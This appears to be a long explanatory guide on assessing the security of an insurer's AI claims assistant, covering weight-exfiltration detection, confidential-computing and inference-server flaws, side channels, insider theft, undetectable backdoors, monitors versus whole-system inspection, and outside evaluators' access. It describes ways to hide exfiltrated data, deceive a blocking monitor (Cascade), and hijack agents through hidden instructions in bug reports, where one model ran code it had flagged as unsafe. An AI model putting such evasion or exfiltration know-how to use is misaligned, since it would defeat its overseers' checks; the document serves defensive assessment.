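Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed repeating the calculation on a trusted server. The software's random choices come from a number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. In one common method, the software uses the seed to generate an offset *g*ᵢ for each token and picks the token with the highest

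*z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the token's logit and *T* sets how random the choice is. Suppose *T* is 1 and two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.9 and offsets of 0.10 and 0.15. Their totals are 5.10 and 5.05, so the software should pick the first. If the server sent the second, something went wrong, though perhaps innocently. Processors round numbers slightly differently, which can reverse the order when two totals are almost equal. A difference of 0.05 is more suspicious than one of 0.0001.

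Rinberg and colleagues report that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, their check cut the information a thief could hide to under 0.5% of what was possible before. Stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% later, a large difference for a service that sends millions of tokens a day.

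The paper didn't specify how to combine the evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. This rule missed every simple attack and raised false alarms on nearly all honest traffic.

Their own detector keeps a running score that starts at 1. For each answer, it records whether any token differed from the expected one by more than a set margin. If *A* is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often it happens in honest answers, the detector multiplies the score by

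1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where λ sets how strongly it reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a normal one by 0.8. If three answers in ten are suspicious, the score grows about 4.6-fold every ten answers and passes the alarm level of 200 after about 35. If only one in ten is suspicious, it shrinks. The full method averages seven such scores with different margins, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

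The group tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the detector caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could change only tokens that were nearly tied, and did much better:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
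| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The detector raised no false alarms in these tests, but the 1,000 streams of honest answers for each model were resampled from a small set. The 1% limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of questions stay as they were during calibration.

For the claims assistant, 20 megabytes of text is about five million tokens. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, stealing the adapter would take almost 60 years, and even at 0.18 bits, the highest rate in the tests, it would take nearly ten. The earlier table's 20 days is the fastest case, where the thief sends raw data. A better encoding could hide more than these attacks did, but the insurer should probably worry about raw copying first. An access key is much smaller than the adapter, so even at 0.03 bits per token, a 40-byte key fits into about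 85 answers, which the assistant sends in three minutes.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's administrators could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by reserving a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. It works in four steps:

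1. The insurer encrypts the model and stores the key in a separate key service.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The key service checks the signature and the hash, and releases the model's key only if both are correct.
4. The server decrypts the model inside the protected area.

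If an administrator has tampered with the serving software, the hash won't match and the model stays encrypted. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for production. Nvidia has since sold several generations of data-centre processors with the feature.

In autumn 2025 three groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat it. All three put a small circuit board between the memory and the rest of the machine.

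| Attack | Memory type | Reported cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel chips and defeated AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, which also undermined Nvidia's protection; on AMD chips, recovered signing keys from software in the protected area |

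WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a shortcut in the memory encryption. To save time, the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. A dishonest technician who stole an attestation key this way could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key service would send it the key to the model. Intel and AMD said the feature was not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

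So confidential computing still protects the insurer against a cloud administrator who has only software access, but not against one who can open the machine. The insurer should ask who can enter the server room, and have the key service accept only chips that the cloud company lists as being in a guarded building. That would block reports forged with a key from a chip bought elsewhere.

### A flaw in an inference server

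Confidential computing also can't help if an attacker takes over the software inside the protected area. In August 2025 the security company Wiz described such an attack on Triton, a widely used Nvidia program that loads models and answers requests.

Triton lets other programs pass it large amounts of data through shared memory, an area that both can read and write. One of its components used a private area of the same kind for internal messages. Wiz found that an oversized request produced an error message containing the private area's name. Triton didn't check who owned the area, so an attacker could register that name as ordinary shared memory and use normal requests to read and change the internal messages. The attacker could then run any code on the server, copy its models, read users' questions and alter the answers.

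An attacker who could reach the server needed no login for any of this. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07. The insurer can reduce the risk from the next such flaw by allowing only its web application to contact the model server and by removing technical details from error messages. RAND lists self-hosted and open-weight deployments without strong isolation among the common failures of high-risk AI systems, and the claims assistant is both self-hosted and open-weight.

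### What timing and packet sizes reveal

A side channel leaks information through how a computer runs, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Banerjee and colleagues describe attackers who rent space on the same hardware as a model and use the hardware's performance counters to infer the model's layers. The best-measured attacks on language models reveal questions and answers rather than weights.

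Many assistants send their answers one token at a time, each in its own encrypted packet. Encryption hides each token's text but not its length. Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of token lengths. It reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

Grouping tokens together makes this harder, but timing still helps an eavesdropper. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used packet sizes and timing to detect conversations on a chosen sensitive topic across 28 models. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, they could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for many models. OpenAI, Microsoft and other providers responded by adding random text to disguise the packet sizes.

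Shared caches create a different leak. A server may keep its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner. Someone can therefore guess how another user's prompt begins, submit the guess and time the response. A quick start suggests the guess was right. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared such caches between customers.

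In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits found that some graphics processors didn't clear part of their memory between programs. On one AMD card, another program on the same machine could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question put to a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer.

The claims assistant can send each answer in a few large blocks of fixed size, which hides the token lengths but makes users wait longer for the first words. It should also keep separate caches for policyholders and handlers. To test whether the caches are separate, the assessor can send a long, unusual prompt from a handler's account, send the same prompt from a policyholder's account, and compare the second prompt's delay before the first word with the delay for new prompts of the same length. They should repeat this a few hundred times because network delays vary.

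### Insiders

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on its AI data centres. For about a year from May 2022, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account while pursuing roles at technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Justice Department said Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that runs them.

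According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google's records of his network activity had contained the evidence for months, but nobody had recognised it.

The files didn't include a model's weights, and 2,000 pages would hardly have counted toward a limit on outbound data. According to RAND's 2026 report, which lists 44 ways to steal training methods, some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers training methods harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. The insurer's labelling guide is hard to protect for the same reason.

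Access to the adapter is easier to control. An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to a few dozen at most, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use a model through software that never gives them the weights.

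The insurer's engineers can test the assistant this way, so perhaps only two administrators need to read the adapter itself. Each should need the other's approval to do so, although this could delay an urgent repair at night. Someone who reports to neither of them should review the access log every week. The assessor can test this review by having an administrator copy a dummy adapter to a personal account and counting the days until anyone asks about it.

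### Models on customers' phones

The insurer might want a phone app that answers questions offline. A model with three billion weights at four bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a modern phone. But the phone's owner then has the file, and none of the controls on the insurer's servers protect it.

Encrypting the model file gives limited protection, because the app has to decrypt it to run the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of those, 41% didn't protect their models at all. Using simple methods to inspect the apps while they ran, the researchers extracted models from 66% of those that did. In total, about four in five of the machine learning apps had models that were either unprotected or extractable this way. The models were much smaller than today's language models, but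 the decryption problem is the same.

Special hardware can keep the weights out of the app's ordinary memory, but the device's owner can still measure the signals it emits. Researchers at North Carolina State University reported in 2024 that they had recorded the electromagnetic signals from a small Google AI chip and recovered the settings of a model's layers with 99.91% accuracy. They didn't recover the weights, but knowing the layers makes it easier to build a surrogate model.

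The insurer should put only a public base model in the app and keep the adapter on its servers. Policyholders could then look up general advice offline, but they would need a connection to ask whether their own claim is covered.

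## Deciding whether to inspect runtime outputs or the whole system

Testing every server, supplier and software version behind the claims assistant could take months, and a single update can make some results out of date. The insurer could instead install a monitor that checks every prompt, answer and tool call and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. This would be simpler and, in some ways, work better.

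### What a monitor does well

A monitor records what the system does, which may differ from what its designers intended. The design document may specify that the policy-database tool reads only policies connected to the claim, but if the tool reads an unrelated policy after a hostile email arrives, the log will contain that read.

Monitoring also works on models that the insurer can't examine. Its translation and scanning providers won't hand over their weights or code, but the insurer can check the text it sends them and gets back. An organisation that rents a closed model for its whole application also can't examine its most important component, but it can check the model's inputs and outputs.

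Some of the material a system uses doesn't exist yet when an inspector visits. A survey of attacks on agents' supply chains (Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books business travel. The agent searches the web for hotels, finds a blog post that promises a discount, and installs a software library that the post recommends. Nobody could have vetted the post or the library in advance, because the agent chose them while working. The claims assistant can't install software, but it reads emails that strangers wrote after its release.

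The computing for repeated monitoring is cheap, but people also have to review the alarms. Suppose a small model checks all 40,000 daily answers, reading 3,000 tokens for each at $0.50 per million tokens. The computing costs $60 a day, or about $22,000 a year, which is roughly the price of one 15-day inspection at $1,500 a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, staff get 40 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes per alarm and $50 an hour, review costs $500 a day, more than eight times as much as the computing.

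### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let whoever planted them change a model's answer. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as changing the amount requested by a few pence, that guarantees approval.

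Suppose the model answers either 1 or −1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, and dishonest training produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input *x* into a nearly identical *x′* for which

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* has practically the same chance of raising an alarm on either classifier:

|P(*D* flags *h̃*) − P(*D* flags *h*)| ≈ 0

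Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two situations. In the first, the tester can only send queries. The company hides a digital signature in the least important digits of the input, and the altered model changes its answer only when the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the altered and original models differ. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which is a reason to give assessors more than query access.

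The other result is worse for inspectors because the tester can't detect the backdoor even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. However, the proof covers just two simple methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer of random units. For random Fourier features, it assumes that lattice problems of the kind used in cryptography can't be solved efficiently. For the network, it assumes the same about finding a tightly connected group planted in a random graph.

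Goldwasser's group didn't extend the second result to language models, so that result doesn't show that the insurer's base model could contain a backdoor and still pass every inspection. A monitor might also miss such a backdoor, because a loan application with a few odd pence looks like any other.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels can't hide a backdoor from a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The training process has to learn the secret trigger from those labels, so the defender can run the same process and learn it too. If a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model. In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked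 for the attacker but stayed hidden from such a defender.

For the insurer, this limits what a dishonest labelling contractor could hide in the adapter, but not what the company that trained the base model could hide, since that company controlled the weights and the random numbers directly. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of the trigger, and usually gets them only from attack tests or after an incident. The insurer should therefore keep its logs, which may contain the examples it needs to work out what a trigger looks like.

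A customer can reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed method, though producing the proof takes much more work than the training. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor, if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is unreliable because backdoors based on signatures can survive it. The insurer would find it simpler to choose a base model from a developer it trusts and have a person review large payments.

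### Losses that never pass through an output

The simplest argument for inspecting the whole system is that thieves can steal from it without using the model. The malicious LiteLLM versions collected keys as soon as Python started, and Mercor's customers risked losing material stored on a supplier's computers. In both cases, the customer's AI system could have kept giving normal answers.

In 2025, IBM researchers tested whether a security team's ordinary network monitoring would detect such thefts by carrying out penetration tests (authorised attacks) on two commercial agent systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

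The first system was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers wrote a bug report containing instructions that the assistant could see but a person reading the page couldn't. The assistant was allowed to run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these features to take control of the container, the isolated environment in which the assistant ran. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

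The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was safe because it had hosted ordinary applications. They had also assumed that when a user sent a bug report to the assistant, the user consented to everything the assistant did next.

The second system let customers build their own agents, including tools that ran Python code. The testers again gained control of the container. They found certificates and addresses for internal services, data from earlier sessions that could have exposed one customer's work to another, and no limits on outbound connections. The language model had identified the requested code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway.

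Two systems are too few to show how common such faults are, and Eykholt's group doesn't name the products. The tests do show that a company with monitoring can still miss an attack on its own agent. They also weaken one argument for full access, since the testers had the first system's code but say they didn't need it. The code saved time, but a determined outsider could have learned similar things by using the assistant.

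The insurer could add more monitors, such as on outbound network traffic and on every use of a key. This would answer much of the objection, but someone has to examine the system first to find out where to put them.

### Harmless outputs that add up

Someone copying the claims assistant might ask it 2,000 questions, and someone extracting the settlement guidance might need only 80. In both cases, every question can be reasonable and every answer correct, so a monitor that judges each answer separately would approve them all.

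The problem also arises without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital agent that discharges several patients earlier than planned. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule on how long the hospital must observe its patients. Another agent gradually lowers the priority of emergency services on a mobile network. Each change passes its own check, but the service then fails to recover within the required time. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper sets out a research agenda without testing a solution.

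A monitor can keep totals, which weakens this argument. It can count the different passages that linked accounts have retrieved, or the unrelated policies that one handler's requests have opened in a day. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests would miss the copying, and according to Lotfi's group this is the usual kind. Inspecting code and servers wouldn't reveal the copying either, because nothing in them is broken.

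Inspection still helps the insurer decide what to count. The monitor can't count how many of the 400 settlement guidance passages someone has collected until somebody has identified them. Inspection may also remove the need to count if it shows that policyholders have no reason to search the guidance.

### Correct parts that are badly joined

A system can leak even when every component works correctly. In the claims assistant's confused deputy problem, the website, the model and the database all do their jobs, but none of them passes along the policyholder's identity.

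In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the code that joins the components of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can control its files, browser and messages. This code builds prompts, reads the model's replies, starts tools and checks permissions. A mistake in it can undo protection elsewhere. For example, a model's refusal has no effect if the code discards it.

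The group collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, each with the faulty code. They used the 229 from before April 2026 to write new rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They then tested the rules once on the 217 later advisories.

| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

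The rules worked about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, so they weren't simply fitted to old faults. But the scoring was generous. A scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the fault, even if the warning was about something else.

The results were much worse on the current version of OpenClaw. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. The group checked 25 warnings from each tool, and only six of the 50 (12%) were correct. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. At ten minutes per warning, checking Semgrep's list alone would take one person more than 14 weeks. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules and none from the broad rules that produced the most warnings, so an assessor should start with the narrow rules.

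The scanners also did badly when a fault depended on what the owner wanted. For example, if a list of forbidden addresses is missing an entry, the code looks exactly like correct code. The new rules detected only 37.5% of these faults with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. An assessor can find more of them by asking the system's owners who should be able to read what, then trying to get around those restrictions.

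The study is good evidence that the code that joins parts of a system contains many faults and that standard scanners miss most of them. It is weaker evidence that correct parts cause faults when combined, because many of the faults were ordinary bugs in a single part that a careful check of that part could have found.

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) combines faults in software, hardware and models. It studied a system in which one model rewrites each question, a second blocks harmful requests and a third answers. The rewriting step was optional, so the system skipped that step if it failed. An attacker could use a known software flaw to crash it, then use a hardware fault to change the blocking model's copy of the question without changing the answering model's copy. The blocking model would approve a harmless-looking question while the answering model received the harmful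 one.

The reported success rates of 57 to 77% are calculations. The best combination, for instance, is

0.993 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.77

where 0.993 is the chance of causing the hardware fault, 0.94 the chance that the blocking model then approves the question, and 0.82 the chance that the answering model complies. The group measured the last two with a set of 50 harmful prompts but took the first from another paper. The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent. It also leaves out the chance of crashing the rewriting step and the difficulty of getting a program onto the same physical machine as the target. The true rate against a commercial service could be far lower.

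The design flaw matters more than the percentage. The blocking model is a runtime monitor, and the attack works by deceiving it, so its log would show an approved question. An assessor has to inspect the monitor too, including what happens when it crashes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring published in October 2026. A METR staff member and a Redwood Research researcher spent three weeks on the test and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

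### What each method could have detected

The table compares three methods on the main incidents and experiments. A component check tests one part at a time, such as a model or a software package. The last column is for an organisation that inspects its whole system only once, before release. The entries are judgements made with hindsight.

| Case | Output monitor | Component check | Whole-system inspection | One inspection before release |
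|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a model's last layer | Yes, if it counts queries | Yes, from the interface settings | Yes | Enough until the settings change |
| Mass copying of Claude | Only by grouping accounts | No; the answers were normal | Yes, with account records | Too early |
| Adapter that repeats claim files | Exact repeats | Yes, with planted records | Yes | Enough until retraining |
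| Base model built to leak training data | Exact repeats | Only if the trigger is in plain English | Can question the model's origin, but may miss the trigger | Could miss it |
| Copying documents with ordinary questions | Only by adding up passages | No; each answer is correct | Yes, from access rights and logs | Could find excessive access |
| EchoLeak | Yes, if it checks image addresses | Part of it, such as the gap in the link remover | Yes, by tracing the route out | Could find it |
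| OpenAI agents' image uploads | Yes, if it covers those agents | No | Yes; the agents had private data and a way to post it | Could find the risk |
| Asana | Only if it knows who owns each record | Yes, with two customers' accounts | Yes | Could find it |
| postmark-mcp | No; the tool added the copy later | Yes, at the harmful version | Yes, if repeated at the update | Too early; 15 versions were clean |
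| LiteLLM, March and October | No | Yes, by comparing the package with its source | Yes, including the exposed keys | Too early for the malicious versions |
| Mercor | No | No | Yes, by listing what the supplier held | Could find the risk |
| Claude Code source map | No | Yes, with a file list | Yes | Only if it covered that release |
| Ding's theft of Google files | No | No | Yes, from access and network logs | Too early |
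| GitHub assistant in IBM's test | Possibly, from its commands | Part of it, such as the command list | Yes, including the weak isolation | Could find it |
| OpenClaw advisories | Some | Most, with many false alarms | More, if the assessor knows the intended rules | Too early for faults in later updates |
| Faults combined in *Cascade* | No; the attack deceives the monitor | The software flaw only | Could find the skipped step and shared hardware | Could find part of it |

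An output monitor could not have worked in six of the 16 cases. Whole-system inspection does well partly because it includes the other two methods by definition, and partly because anyone reviewing a past case knows where to look. The selection of cases also favours inspection, because the cases are public and companies rarely announce that a monitor has blocked a leak.

The last column is the best reason not to rely on inspection alone. Someone who examined postmark-mcp before its sixteenth version would correctly have found nothing wrong. The insurer needs an inspection to find its weak points and a monitor to watch them afterwards. If it can afford only one at first, it should choose the inspection, because otherwise it won't know what the monitor misses.

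### What access an assessor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that assessors who can only send queries may miss serious problems and can't easily explain the ones they find. Assessors who have the weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. The group also wants assessors to see training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests, which the weights don't reveal.

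The insurer pays its assessor by the day, so there is little point in having the assessor guess facts that the insurer's engineers could provide in an hour, although IBM's first penetration test shows that outsiders can sometimes manage without those facts.

| Access | What it makes possible | What the assessor could leak |
|---|---|---|
| An account for each kind of user | Tests of access rights and document copying | Answers and retrieved passages |
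| Logs and a test server | Tracing a question through the system | Users' questions and policy records |
| Code, settings and a list of keys without their values | Finding badly joined parts and excessive permissions | A guide to the system's weaknesses |
| Use of the weights on the insurer's server | Calculating how likely the model is to repeat a record | The adapter, if the assessor can also copy it |
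| Supplier contracts and interviews with staff | Finding forgotten copies and unofficial practices | Suppliers' secrets and staff members' names |

The assessor can check what a key permits without having the real key. Dummy records work as well as real medical records for testing whether one user can read another's records. To test memorisation, the insurer's engineers can run the calculation on real records and give the assessor only the probabilities.

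### When the assessor becomes a leak

METR's own experience shows why these limits matter. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran an application on a personal cloud server. A programming mistake turned off the login without warning, and an attacker stole the key to METR's account for public AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits (METR, 2026). Staff didn't notice because they were used to heavy traffic and errors, and the key had no spending limit.

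In May, a public tool for viewing test results had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to contain only results from less sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included results from more sensitive ones. An outside researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

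METR sorts companies' information into four groups: published results, work with public models, work with private models or hidden reasoning, and secrets such as model designs and release dates. It restricts the last two to staff who need them. After the incidents, it separated its public applications from its internal systems, made its credentials expire sooner, and added spending alerts.

The insurer can require similar measures in its contract. The assessor should work on the insurer's own computers, use access keys that expire on the last day of the assessment, and leave the adapter and claim files where they are. The final report also needs protection, because it describes weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

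### What happens when the owner can censor the report

Large AI developers are now dealing with the same problem. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, including company computers and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access.

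Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models remain off limits to evaluators. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. These rules make a leak less likely, but someone familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that information that companies regard as valuable property can also matter for judging risk.

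OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models.

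A separate METR assessment, published on 5 November, shows how deep access lets an assessor check a company's public claims. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which someone with only the public version could not do, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

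Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

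The insurer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking for two versions of the assessment. The full version goes to the people who will repair the faults. The short version, for customers and regulators, gives the scope, the tests, the number of serious faults and the kinds of information left out. The assessor, not the insurer, should state whether the omissions change the conclusion. If a supplier offers the insurer a similar summary for its own system, the insurer should ask what the assessor wasn't allowed to see.

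### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally calls for both kinds of check. ETSI's standard requires developers to test models and systems before release and operators to test them before deployment, and it recommends using independent security testers. It also requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analysing the logs for unusual behaviour. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations evaluate a system's security, monitor its behaviour in use, and involve assessors who didn't build it.

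The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

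Under these documents, an organisation should test and monitor, but it decides how many days to spend on each check. An assessor who tells the insurer that its system "meets the standard" should therefore also list the tests and how long they took.

### How to spend 15 days

A useful way to compare two checks is to estimate

value per day = (chance of finding a fault × loss avoided) / days needed

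Suppose a two-day test of access rights has a 20% chance of preventing a £500,000 loss. The test is worth £50,000 per day of work. A ten-day test for hardware faults with a 1% chance of preventing the same loss is worth £500 per day. These figures are guesses, but the order would stay the same even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. A check that could prevent a loss the insurer would not survive should still come first, however unlikely the loss.

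For the claims assistant, one assessor could spend 15 days like this:

| Days | Work | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Draw the map with the engineers and trace a real question | Every later test depends on it |
| 3 | Check what each key permits and whether old keys still work | Engineers can fix faults in minutes |
| 4–5 | Ask for dummy policies and restricted memos from each kind of account | An ordinary user could exploit a fault immediately |
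| 6–8 | Send hostile emails and test every route out | A stranger can attack without an account |
| 9 | Check software versions, hashes and build tools | Many systems can install a bad update automatically |
| 10–11 | Search for copies of the adapter and claim files, including at the contractor | Old copies often have weaker protection |
| 12–13 | Measure how readily the adapter repeats claim records | The test needs planted records and more preparation |
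| 14 | Turn off each filter and monitor in a test copy, and see whether requests still get through | By now the assessor knows which ones matter |
| 15 | Retest the repairs and finish the report | A repair can fail or create a new fault |

An assessor with only five days should do the work for days 1 to 5 and state what the assessment leaves out. The insurer can test for last-layer extraction later because its base model is public. Testing for physical attacks on the rented servers can also wait, unless the cloud company allows outsiders into its server rooms.

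### When to inspect again

A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when to inspect, because faults last for very different lengths of time. If a fault lasts *d* days and the insurer checks every *T* days, starting on a random date, the chance that a check falls within those *d* days is *d*/*T*, or 1 if *d* is greater than *T*.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Chance with a yearly check | Chance with a check every 91 days |
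|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's unrevoked key, before the attacker used it | 136 days | 37% | 100% |
| Harmful postmark-mcp version, before a public database listed it | 9 days | 2.5% | 10% |
| LiteLLM version 1.107.0 on PyPI | 104 minutes | 0.02% | 0.08% |

These are the chances that a review happens at the right time, and the assessor could still overlook the fault. A review every three months suits keys, permissions and supplier records. For software, the insurer needs an automatic check at every update, because no affordable review schedule would catch a package that is malicious for less than two hours.

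Events that should trigger a new test at once include a new base model or adapter, a new tool, a changed tool description, a new group of users, a new supplier and the departure of an administrator. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The insurer doesn't have to repeat all 15 days of work each time. If it adds a tool for booking repairs, the assessor can add the tool to the map, check whose rights it uses, and send another round of hostile emails. A retrained adapter needs the memorisation test again, but the keys and the email tool don't need retesting if they haven't changed.

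An alarm from the monitor should also lead to an inspection of the route involved. If the monitor blocks an email containing someone else's policy, the assessor still has to find out why the database released it, because the next request might send the record through an unmonitored channel.
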